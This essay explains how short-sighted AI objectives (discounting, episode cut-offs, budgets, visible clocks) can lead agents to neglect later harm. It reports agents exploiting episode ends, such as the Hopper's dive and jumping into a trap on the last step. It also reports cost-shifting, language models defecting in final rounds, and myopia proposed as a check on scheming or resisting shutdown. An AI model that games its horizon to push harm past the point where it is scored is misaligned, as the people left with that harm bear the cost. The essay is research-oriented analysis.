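# Do short-sighted AI objectives lead to neglect of long-term consequences?

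## What makes an AI's objective short-sighted?

A short-sighted, or myopic, objective scores an AI system only on what happens soon after it acts. A chat assistant might be scored on a user's reaction to one reply, and a coding system on whether a program passes its tests that afternoon. Later effects, good or bad, don't change the score. Many systems have objectives like this for practical reasons, and some safety researchers recommend them. But such a system may have no reason to avoid damage that appears after the scoring ends.

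Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists how to balance short-term and long-term objectives as one of the questions that have remained constant through all the field's changes.

### Rewards, episodes and discounting

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, calls the learner and decision-maker the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. At each step of their interaction, the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the *reward*.

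The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A search that starts on a high charge never ends in a rescue, but it may leave the charge low, which leaves the robot with worse options afterwards. That drawback matters only to an agent whose objective includes later steps.

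Some tasks break naturally into separate runs, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. Each run is an *episode*: it ends, the environment resets, and the next run begins independently of how the last one finished. What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. Other tasks have no natural end, and there the plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight:

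G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. (Sutton and Barto number the rewards from one, so their exponent is k − 1, but the weights are the same.) With γ = 0 only the present reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call this case "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted.

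A common rule of thumb puts an agent's horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step for ever. An agent with γ = 0.9 has a horizon of 10 steps because it values that endless stream as much as 10 undiscounted rewards, and an agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, however. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. This number is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. For a share of 5 per cent, it is nearly three times the rule of thumb when γ is close to 1.

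| γ | Rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ) | Share of the weight beyond that point | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 25% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 299 |

The discount factor γ alone does not show how short-sighted a system is, because it sets the horizon in steps, and a step can last a microsecond or a month. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) deals with controlling a simulated rocket engine. In that engine, a detonation front passes a given point in about 0.01 of the model's time units, while the slow processes behind a change of operating mode take 10 to 100 units. A controller with γ = 0.99 that acted every 0.01 units would have a horizon of about one unit. With γ = 0.9 and an action every 10 units, the horizon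 would be about 100 units.

The discount factor, γ, can determine an agent's choice by itself. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an agent a modest immediate reward or a large delayed one and varies only γ. The agent takes the immediate reward when γ is below 0.5 and pursues the delayed one when γ is above 0.5. In another of the paper's examples, the agent picks one branch when γ is very small, the other when γ is intermediate, and the first again when γ is very large. This pattern can arise when an option brings a good reward soon and a large penalty much later. A very short objective leaves out both the reward and the penalty, an intermediate one includes the reward but hardly any of the penalty, and a long one includes both. Lengthening an objective slightly can therefore make an agent's choice worse.

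### A cut-off and a steep discount

An objective that counts rewards only until the end of an episode ignores any later harm, however large. Discounting reduces the weight of later harms gradually, so a large enough harm can still change the decision. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a harm 50 steps away keeps about half a per cent of its weight, and would outweigh the present gain if it were 200 times as large. The two methods coincide only at the extreme. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that setting γ to 0 is the same as setting the horizon to a single step. Many systems use both, discounting rewards within each episode and ignoring everything after it ends.

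A cut-off can also move with the agent, so that it always counts the next ten steps and no others. A task in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* shows how this can make an agent wait forever. The agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first takes a certain action at step k, so waiting always raises the reward slightly. An agent with a fixed deadline acts at the last step before the deadline. An agent with a moving window plans to act at the end of the window, but the window moves forward at every step, so it never acts. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.9 acts at the fourth step, because after that the discount for waiting outweighs the increase in reward. The paper also notes that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

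### Four lengths behind the word "myopic"

Suppose an AI agent maintains the machinery in a factory. A cooling pump has stopped because of a worn bearing, and the agent must get it running today. It can grease the old bearing and restart the pump within the hour, or fit a new bearing, which takes until the evening. The greased bearing will probably seize within a month and wreck the motor. The agent earns reward for every hour the pump runs before midnight, when the episode ends.

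Whether this agent is myopic depends on which of four lengths one has in mind:

- The *objective horizon* is how far ahead outcomes count in what the agent maximises. For the pump agent it ends at midnight.
- The *predictive horizon* is how far ahead the agent can forecast the results of its actions, whether or not they count for it.
- The *search depth* is how many steps ahead a planner compares actions explicitly before it estimates the rest.
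- The *feedback horizon* is how long after an action its results can still affect the training signal for that action.

Any of these can be short while the other three are long. For example, engineers might train the agent by scoring each repair a month later. If a good first day nearly always meant a good month on the training pumps, the agent might learn simply to maximise today's running hours. It could forecast the seized bearing and compare repair schedules for the whole month, but neither ability would change its choice, because its objective doesn't count anything that happens after today.

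An agent with a short predictive horizon can neglect later consequences because it can't predict them, even if its objective covers them. It may maximise running hours over the whole year, search through long schedules, and have been trained on results measured after a year. But if its model of wear is useless beyond a week, it will judge the greased bearing and the new one equally sound. A better model would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help an agent whose objective ends today.

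Search depth is a property of the planner. Suppose that the agent values the whole year and has a good model of wear, but compares only the next three actions. Its choice then depends on how it values the state after those three steps. If it adds a *terminal value*, a number for how good that state is for what follows, a pump with a new bearing can score higher than a pump with a greased one. Otherwise, the comparison leaves out the bearing even though the objective includes it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) makes a related distinction between the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem and is used to measure how good a policy really is, and the planning horizon, which the designer can choose. The two are easy to confuse because planners that search through trees of possible actions usually convert a discount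 factor into a depth with the same 1/(1 − γ) rule.

The feedback horizon is short if a supervisor scores each of an agent's repairs at the end of the shift and nobody ever revises the score. If the agent greases a bearing, the bearing's performance next month cannot affect training. The supervisor can still mark the agent down if the bearing looks likely to fail later, and an agent trained this way may learn to plan for the whole year.

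### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

An agent trained only on immediate feedback is not necessarily short-sighted. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith imagines a model that engineers train to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of maximising coins over all time, because that goal may earn just as much reward in training. Training exerts no direct pressure towards the longer goal, but it may not remove it either. Carlsmith draws a comparison with humans, some of whom try to influence events a trillion years away even though evolution has had only a few billion years to act. A milder example involves no hidden goals. Language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues observe.

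A designer can also be wrong about how short-sighted the training is. Carlsmith distinguishes the period that designers choose to call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes the agent to optimise. If training runs from January to July, no update can reflect consequences more than six months after an action, but within that limit the length of the second period depends on the details of the algorithm.

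Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting earns more reward in the present round, while cooperating raises the reward available in the next. With γ = 0, the agent should defect every time. Agents trained with simple policy gradients, which adjust behaviour directly towards whatever brought reward, did defect. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and acts on those estimates, sometimes learned to cooperate. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, two cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time. A second layer of selection can have a similar effect. In population-based training, many learners run in parallel, and the procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies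 of the best fifth. This selection depends on results that no single learner's own updates take into account, so the whole procedure has a longer feedback horizon than its inner loop.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that myopia is "non-trivial to implement". They made their game extremely simple so that an agent exposed to the incentive would be sure to act on it. The game is therefore a good test of algorithms but a poor guide to how often large systems develop the same behavior.

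### Why anyone proposes short objectives

Engineers discount future rewards partly to make learning more stable, since the distant future is hard to predict and returns that include it vary widely from run to run. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges that this biases the objective. Short-sighted objectives are also meant to make agents safer. Money, computing power, influence over supervisors and protection from being switched off are mostly useful later, so an agent that gains nothing later has less reason to acquire them. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a co-author give the example of an agent that imitates a human and counts only the present step. It will never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an agent may know how to set up a trick that pays off in a later step, but has no incentive to try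 because it has no stake in that step's reward.

### What "entail" could mean

The same indifference makes people worry about the bearing. An agent with no reason to scheme for next month's reward may also have no reason to prevent next month's damage. But the claim that short-sighted objectives entail neglect of later harm can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

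Here, neglect means acting in a way that causes later harm that another available action would have avoided. If the factory has run out of grease and the agent therefore fits the new bearing instead of greasing the old one, it has neglected nothing, even though the effects next month played no part in its decision.

If the claim is that every agent with a short objective neglects later harm, a single counterexample disproves it. For example, fitting a new bearing might happen to be the quicker repair as well as the one that prevents later damage. The claim is harder to dismiss if it covers only cases in which the action that is best today does damage later.

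A looser claim is that such agents tend to neglect later harm. Thought experiments cannot settle this, because it depends on how often the work people give AI systems forces a choice between earning reward now and avoiding harm later, and on what trained systems do in those cases.

The claim may instead be that agents with short objectives neglect later harm unless something is added. The factory's engineers could inspect the pump at midnight and reward the agent based on the pump's condition, have a supervisor score the choice of repair, or forbid greasing worn bearings. Each of these works within the day, so the objective still ends at midnight. But someone has to know by midnight what a greased bearing will do in a month, and with the inspection or the score, the reward has to reflect that knowledge.

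## Why would a short horizon lead an agent to neglect later harm?

The worry about the greased bearing comes from an argument with four premises:

1. The action that earns the most within the objective horizon causes harm later, and another available action would avoid that harm.
2. The harm falls outside the objective horizon.
3. Nothing that counts within the horizon tracks the harm.
4. The agent chooses whichever action earns the most within the horizon.

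If all four hold, the agent chooses the harmful action. Let r be what an action earns within the horizon and h the harm it does afterwards. The agent ranks actions by r alone, and h doesn't affect r, either directly or through earlier warning signs. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest r, however large its h.

Foresight alone doesn't avoid this conclusion, because predicting h doesn't change r.

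*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warns that training agents to maximise only the present step's reward leaves the user responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) applies this worry to chat assistants. Developers commonly train these assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgments of replies. Most of those judgments concern a single reply at the moment it appears, and methods that check replies against written principles generally have the same limit. This supports the second and third premises for chat assistants, but it doesn't show how often the reply people like best also harms them later. The 2026 paper treats conflict between short-term and long-term objectives as something to identify case by case.

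Each premise can fail:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The best action for now does harm later | The durable repair is also the most profitable one today, or a rule forbids the harmful repair |
| The harm falls outside the horizon | The designers lengthen the horizon, or use discounting instead of a cut-off |
| Nothing within the horizon tracks the harm | The reward includes a price for the condition of the pump at midnight, or a supervisor's forecast |
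| The agent maximises the short objective | Training has produced an agent with other goals, or one that overlooks the profitable shortcut |

For example, Farquhar and colleagues propose non-myopic approval, which makes the third premise false. It keeps the objective to a single step but has an overseer reward actions that look useful in the long run. The fourth premise can fail because the reward from the training environment may differ from the utility that the agent is internally trying to maximise, as *Open Problems with Myopia* explains.

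Some people who favour short objectives accept all four premises and argue that longer objectives would be worse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. The paper lists as one advantage that mistakes in the reward function about far-future events have no immediate effect on safety. But correct instructions about those events would have no effect either.

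### The pump in numbers

Suppose that greasing the old bearing earns 10 today but causes a loss of 1,000 when the motor fails 30 days later. Fitting a new bearing earns 8 and causes no loss. If the agent discounts by a factor of γ each day, greasing is worth 10 − 1,000γ³⁰ and replacement is worth 8. The agent therefore greases the bearing when 1,000γ³⁰ is less than 2, or when γ is below about 0.81.

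| Daily γ | What a loss of 1,000 on day 30 counts for today | Choice | Loss above which the agent fits the new bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 740 | New bearing | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 42 | New bearing | 47 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | Grease | 1,616 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000009 | Grease | about 2.1 billion |
| Cut-off before day 30 | 0 | Grease | none |

At γ = 0.9, the agent's horizon is only 10 days by the usual rule of thumb, yet it avoids a loss that is 30 days away. Discounting leaves the loss with 4 per cent of its original weight, which is still enough to outweigh the 2 points at stake today. If the agent's objective instead cut off before then, the agent would ignore the loss, however large it was.

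A penalty inside the horizon can change the agent's choice even if it is much smaller than the later harm. In this example, an inspector who deducts 3 points at midnight for a greased bearing changes the choice, although the real loss is 1,000. The inspector has to recognise a bearing that will fail but doesn't have to estimate the damage.

An agent that makes a decision every hour with γ = 0.99 has a daily discount factor of 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79, so it greases the bearing.

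An agent that discounts can also put off a necessary cost for ever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move along a line from position 0 to position 5. Moving from 0 to 1 costs 1, moving from 1 to 2 costs 2, and so on, so the trip costs 15 before discounting. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 per step and gets it nowhere. With γ = 0.9, pushing for ever has a discounted cost of 10, while the trip has a discounted cost of 11.4. The robot therefore never sets out, even though the trip takes only five steps and its rule-of-thumb horizon is ten. It would set out if γ were above about 0.92.

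Georgiev and colleagues prove that, for some choice of costs and discount factor, this can happen in any problem where a robot can either reach its goal or go round in circles. The proof doesn't show how common the failure is. They recommend measuring real costs, such as time or energy, and ending the sum when the robot reaches its goal, which makes discounting unnecessary.

### Ignoring later costs and creating them

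An agent can neglect later harm through indifference. Suppose the fastest way to clean the pump is with a solvent that corrodes a pipe by next month. The agent gains nothing from the corrosion. If someone replaced the solvent with a harmless one that worked just as fast, the agent would use it and earn the same reward.

Cost-shifting is different because the agent gains now by causing the later harm. An agent that skips an hour of maintenance saves the hour by letting the pump wear out sooner. It has no more desire to do damage than the agent with the solvent, but it gains more by finding more burdens to postpone, and a better optimiser will tend to find more of them. The side effects of an indifferent agent have no such tendency to get worse, and some may be beneficial.

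Cost-shifting requires a loss within the horizon, a way to postpone it, and an objective that gives the postponed loss less weight. With a cut-off, an agent gains by postponing a loss past the end even if the loss grows a hundredfold. With discounting, the growth matters. If a loss grows by a factor g at each step, postponing it for k steps multiplies its present weight by (γg)ᵏ, so the agent gains only when g is less than 1/γ. For γ = 0.9, the loss must grow by less than about 11 per cent per step. In the pump example, a saving of 2 becomes a loss of 1,000 in 30 days, growing by about 23 per cent a day. An agent therefore postpones this loss only if γ is below 1/1.23, or about 0.81, as before.

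In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about objectives that leave something out. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot's objective counts only some of those attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts.

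Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can include any two in the objective. Whichever pair they choose, the total benefit rises at first and eventually falls below its starting level.

The model has no time horizon, but a pump's condition next month could be one of the omitted attributes. The theorem would then apply only if today's output and next month's condition competed for something, such as a mechanic's hours, and the robot could trade one for the other. A new bearing that improves both involves no such trade-off. The theorem also describes the result of optimising until no gains remain, and an agent with one shift to work may stop far short of that.

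Planning software for electricity systems is a practical example in which the objective is known, because the software directly computes the cheapest plan. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) explains that a planner with a fixed final stage has no reason to save energy for later, so it would empty the store. Using the stored energy saves the cost of generating more within the horizon, and whoever runs the system next has to refill the store. The researchers therefore impose a very high penalty if the store doesn't end at its starting level, though they call this a coarse approximation of what the remaining energy is worth. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) describes a related distortion in investment planning. Equipment installed near the end of the horizon looks like poor value because the plan includes its full installation cost but only a few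 years of its use.

### When an agent cannot lose more than it has

The pump agent escapes a loss because it comes too late, but an agent can also escape a loss because it is too large. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that bear losses only until their resources run out. In one example, an agent invests for a company. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent's rewards stop, but the company's owners may still have debts to pay.

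In their model, the agent has a budget b, and each reward or loss changes the budget. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and receives nothing more. A loss that exceeds the budget therefore costs the agent only the budget, so in place of the true reward R the agent faces a *clipped reward*:

clipped reward = max(−b, R)

The value of an action has two parts. The limited-liability term is the expected clipped reward in the current round, and it encourages gambling because the agent receives all of any gain but bears only part of a large loss. The survival term is the expected value of the remaining rounds, counting only the cases in which the agent still has some budget, and it encourages caution. Bista gives the example of a drone with a low battery that can either hover over a crowd of users or recharge. Hovering earns more now, but if the battery runs out, the drone fails its mission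 and loses later rewards. The last round has no later rewards to protect, so only the limited-liability term remains.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with a chat assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget runs out, the user ends the conversation. A satisfied user gives a reward of 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has a budget of 10, expects one more round, and can respond in three ways:

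| Response | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But the assistant can lose at most 10, so −20 and −100 are equally bad for it, and it chooses the answer less likely to go wrong, which also has the worst possible outcome. In the final round, the assistant prefers the extremely detailed answer whenever its budget is below 50.

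The general results follow the same pattern. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest expected reward. An agent with a small budget tends to choose the action most likely to let it continue when many rounds are left, and to gamble when few are left.

Running out of budget resembles the end of an episode because nothing that happens afterwards affects the agent's return. But an agent can avoid running out of budget by being careful, whereas an episode ends on schedule whatever the agent does. The end of an episode also leaves every later harm out of the return, however small, while a budget leaves out only the part of a loss that exceeds it. The loss of 100 in the example arrives immediately, so it falls within the objective horizon, but the assistant still escapes 90 of it. A short horizon doesn't cause this escape, but it makes the gamble more attractive by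 leaving fewer future rewards at risk.

### Remedies and their limits

Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user, even from −100 to −1,000,000, doesn't help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 still loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that designers should instead reward outcomes that the dangerous action cannot produce. Asking for more detail is the only action that leads to a neutral user, so a bonus of more than 8 for that outcome would make asking the best choice. A bonus for satisfied users wouldn't work, because the extremely detailed answer satisfies users more often than any other. If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, its two remaining answers would share an outcome, and the method wouldn't be guaranteed to work.

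This limit depends on the designers being able to attach rewards to outcomes and budgets but not to actions. If a supervisor could see which answer the assistant chose, they could take 2 points off for the extremely detailed one, even when the user liked it. That would reduce its value to the assistant from 9 to 7.1, below the 8 for the moderate answer.

Designers can also lengthen the horizon. The number of extra rounds they need is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and risky actions. Other things being equal, a 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin requires about 50 times as many extra rounds as a 1-in-20 risk. But a longer horizon can make an agent too cautious. An assistant with a small budget may keep asking for more detail to build up satisfaction slowly, when a moderate answer would serve the user better.

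### Do language models gamble when they have little to lose?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on a small version of their problem. Each model had a budget of $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. With ten rounds, every model chose silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told they could think as much as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning still chose silver.

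Gold is the right choice for a player who maximises expected winnings over three rounds, because it leads to an average final budget of $6.88 with the best play afterwards, compared with $6.50 for silver. The models that took the gamble therefore followed the stated objective most closely. The researchers present the test as an illustration and make no claim of statistical significance. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, so the test shows little about what they would do without that instruction.

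Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with newer models in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had six models play poker and reduced one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models became more cautious and entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its play.

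These results count against a general tendency to gamble when resources are low, but they don't test the case in which Jarne Ornia and colleagues predict gambling. A small stack in poker limits gains as well as losses, because a player with 100 chips can win only 100 from each opponent. The prompt also didn't include the number of hands remaining, so the models had no sign that the game was about to end.

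## What do agents do as an episode runs out?

An agent that can tell when an episode is about to end may behave sensibly for most of it and recklessly at the end. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) analysed this behaviour and distinguished two kinds of task that look alike in code. In some, the time limit is part of the task, as in a race against the clock. In others, the task has no natural end, and engineers interrupt each run only so that training covers a wider variety of situations.

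### Seeing the clock

If a robot has ten steps to reach a goal, its chance of success depends on how many steps remain, as well as on its position and speed. From the same position, it might reach the goal with nine steps left but not with one. A state should include everything that affects what can happen next, so it should include the time remaining.

An agent that can't tell how much time is left meets situations that look identical but have different futures, so the end of the episode seems to come at random. The apparent chance that a state ends the episode also depends on the agent's own behavior. If the agent spends all T steps of an episode in its starting state, that state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T, but if it always leaves immediately, the probability seems to be zero.

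Pardo and colleagues gave agents the time remaining in the episode as an extra input, a method they call *time-awareness*. They compared agents with and without it on 19 simulated control tasks. Time-awareness raised scores on several tasks and made training more stable, especially when the agents didn't discount later rewards.

But a clock also shows an agent when harm stops counting. In the *Last Moment* problem, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap with no exit, and every later step there costs 1. Suppose the episode lasts ten steps:

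| When the agent jumps | Penalties before the episode ends | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Step 8 | 2 | −1 |
| Step 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

In a ten-step episode, an agent that can observe the time remaining learns to wait for nine steps and jump into the trap on the tenth. Without that information, an agent can't tell the last step from the first, so the best it can do is stay out of the trap.

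The pump agent from the earlier sections has a similar incentive. A repair made at nine in the morning that fails by noon would lose the agent most of the day's running hours, but one made at eleven at night has to last only the hour left in the episode.

Hiding the clock does not reliably remove this incentive. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can work out the time from other observations, such as how far a robot has travelled. Agents without a clock also fail in other ways. One simulated robot, trained without discounting, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling over.

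### Diving for the line

That robot was the Hopper, a single leg that earns reward for moving forward. Its episode ends early if its body drops below 0.7 metres. In episodes of 300 steps, the version with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit. It gained some distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". Sprinters also dive for the line, which makes sense if only the race matters. The robot's dive is a fault only if someone needs it to be upright afterwards.

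Time pressure can also make an agent accept a risk that does count in its objective. In the *Queue of Cars* task, a car is stuck in slow traffic nine places from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50 per cent chance of moving forward, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving forward but a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

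When the car is one place from the exit, its chances of success (choosing the better action at every later step) are as follows:

| Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

Overtaking is therefore the better choice only on the last step. Pardo and colleagues found that agents with a clock learned to adjust their risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents without one each settled on a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves, and the mix depended on the random starting conditions of training.

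The car earns nothing whether it collides or arrives late, so when it is about to be late, it has little to lose by overtaking. Its position resembles the limited liability of an agent that is nearly out of budget. If the deadline is real, giving the car a longer-term objective won't necessarily help, and the designers may have to add a penalty for collisions. If the deadline exists only to make training easier, they can let the agent count the value of arriving after it.

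### Short episodes without a short objective

Pardo and colleagues' method for the second case is *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping means using a learned estimate of future value in place of rewards that the agent hasn't yet observed. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this at every step. They move their estimate of a state's value towards a target:

- If the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell, the target is the reward r.
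- Otherwise, the target is r + γ × (the estimated value of the next state).

The method applies the second rule when time runs out. The environment still resets, but the agent's estimates include what would probably have happened if the run had continued.

In the Last Moment problem, this keeps the agent out of the trap. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent's estimate of the trap's value starts at 0. Each step in the trap gives a reward of −1, so the first target is −1. The next is −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, and the one after that is about −2.97. With enough updates, the estimate approaches −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, even though no episode lasts more than ten steps. Jumping is then worth 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, while staying out is worth 0, so the agent stays out even on the last step. With γ below 0.5, however, the agent would jump even if its objective never ended.

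The Hopper shows the same effect on a larger scale. Pardo and colleagues report that an agent trained with this method in episodes of only 200 steps, less than two seconds of hopping, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. (The paper's introduction gives 200 steps, but its description of the experiment gives 300.) In another task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets. The researchers trained agents in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and tested them for 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

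Short training runs therefore need not produce short-sighted behaviour. The objective horizon was long even though the episode was short. The learned estimate at the cut-off works much like a terminal value in a planner.

However, the estimate has to be reliable. Hopping is repetitive, so the states just after the cut-off resemble states the robot has already visited in other runs. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting runs from varied states when short episodes would otherwise leave parts of the environment unexplored. A pump agent trained in one-day episodes that always began with a sound bearing might never encounter a seized one, and bootstrapping would then have no data on how such failures affect reward.

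### Terminated and truncated episodes

Current software distinguishes between two ways an episode can end. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, used to return a single signal, "done", for both. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, return two signals instead. An episode is *terminated* if it reaches an end defined by the task, and *truncated* if something outside the task cuts it short. A learning algorithm should assign no future value after termination, but after truncation it should bootstrap, which means using its own estimate of the value of continuing.

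Many programmers had treated the two cases as the same. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a common algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. Only one handled the distinction correctly. So engineers could give an agent misleading estimates of the future by copying one line of code.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) illustrates the distinction between terminating and truncating an episode with a racing car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it while heading for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the line only truncates the episode, the car has an incentive to drive as though the race will continue, so it will finish a little more slowly but more safely.

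A time limit can count as either termination or truncation. If it is part of the task, it counts as termination, and the agent's observations should include the time left. Gymnasium can't automatically determine which kind of limit the designers intended. In an example environment from Bista, an empty battery terminates the episode and reaching the maximum number of steps truncates it. If the step limit counted as termination instead, the agent would have no reason to save battery for after the limit.

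Newer libraries have adopted the same convention. *Jaxnasium* (2026) returns both signals and saves the last observation before each reset, so an algorithm can estimate the value of the state in which the run stopped.

### Games with a known last round

The end of an interaction can also change how an agent treats others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

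Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which to retaliate, so both defect. Since nothing in round nine can change that, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so they defect in all ten. This reasoning is called *backward induction*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a game in which players give up some of their own payoff to help others. The proof works for any discount factor, so even patient players don't cooperate when everyone knows which round is last.

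The argument assumes that each player expects the other to reason in the same way. If the other player instead cooperates in the first round and then copies one's previous move, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. This earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models in games that they were told would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Human players typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round.

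Gemini's sudden change resembles the Hopper's dive, since both come only when the consequences can no longer affect the score. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be applying backward induction. Points described in a prompt are different from rewards used in training, so these games are better evidence of the models' habits than of the effects of a short training objective.

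Players also have to know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the end. The paper originally compared this with the prediction from backward induction, but withdrew the comparison in a correction because the models couldn't identify the last round.

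Even models with information about the horizon may respond to it crudely. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated less when the game had a fixed length, but didn't reason backwards from the last round. Smaller models did not respond to the difference. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model cooperated every time, even when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last.

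### Language-model agents near a limit

Developers now sometimes also tell language-model agents how close they are to a limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that shows an agent, after each step, how many tokens (fragments of text) it has left. Most research on such limits measures whether agents keep to them. There is little evidence that agents skip checks or take more risks as a limit approaches.

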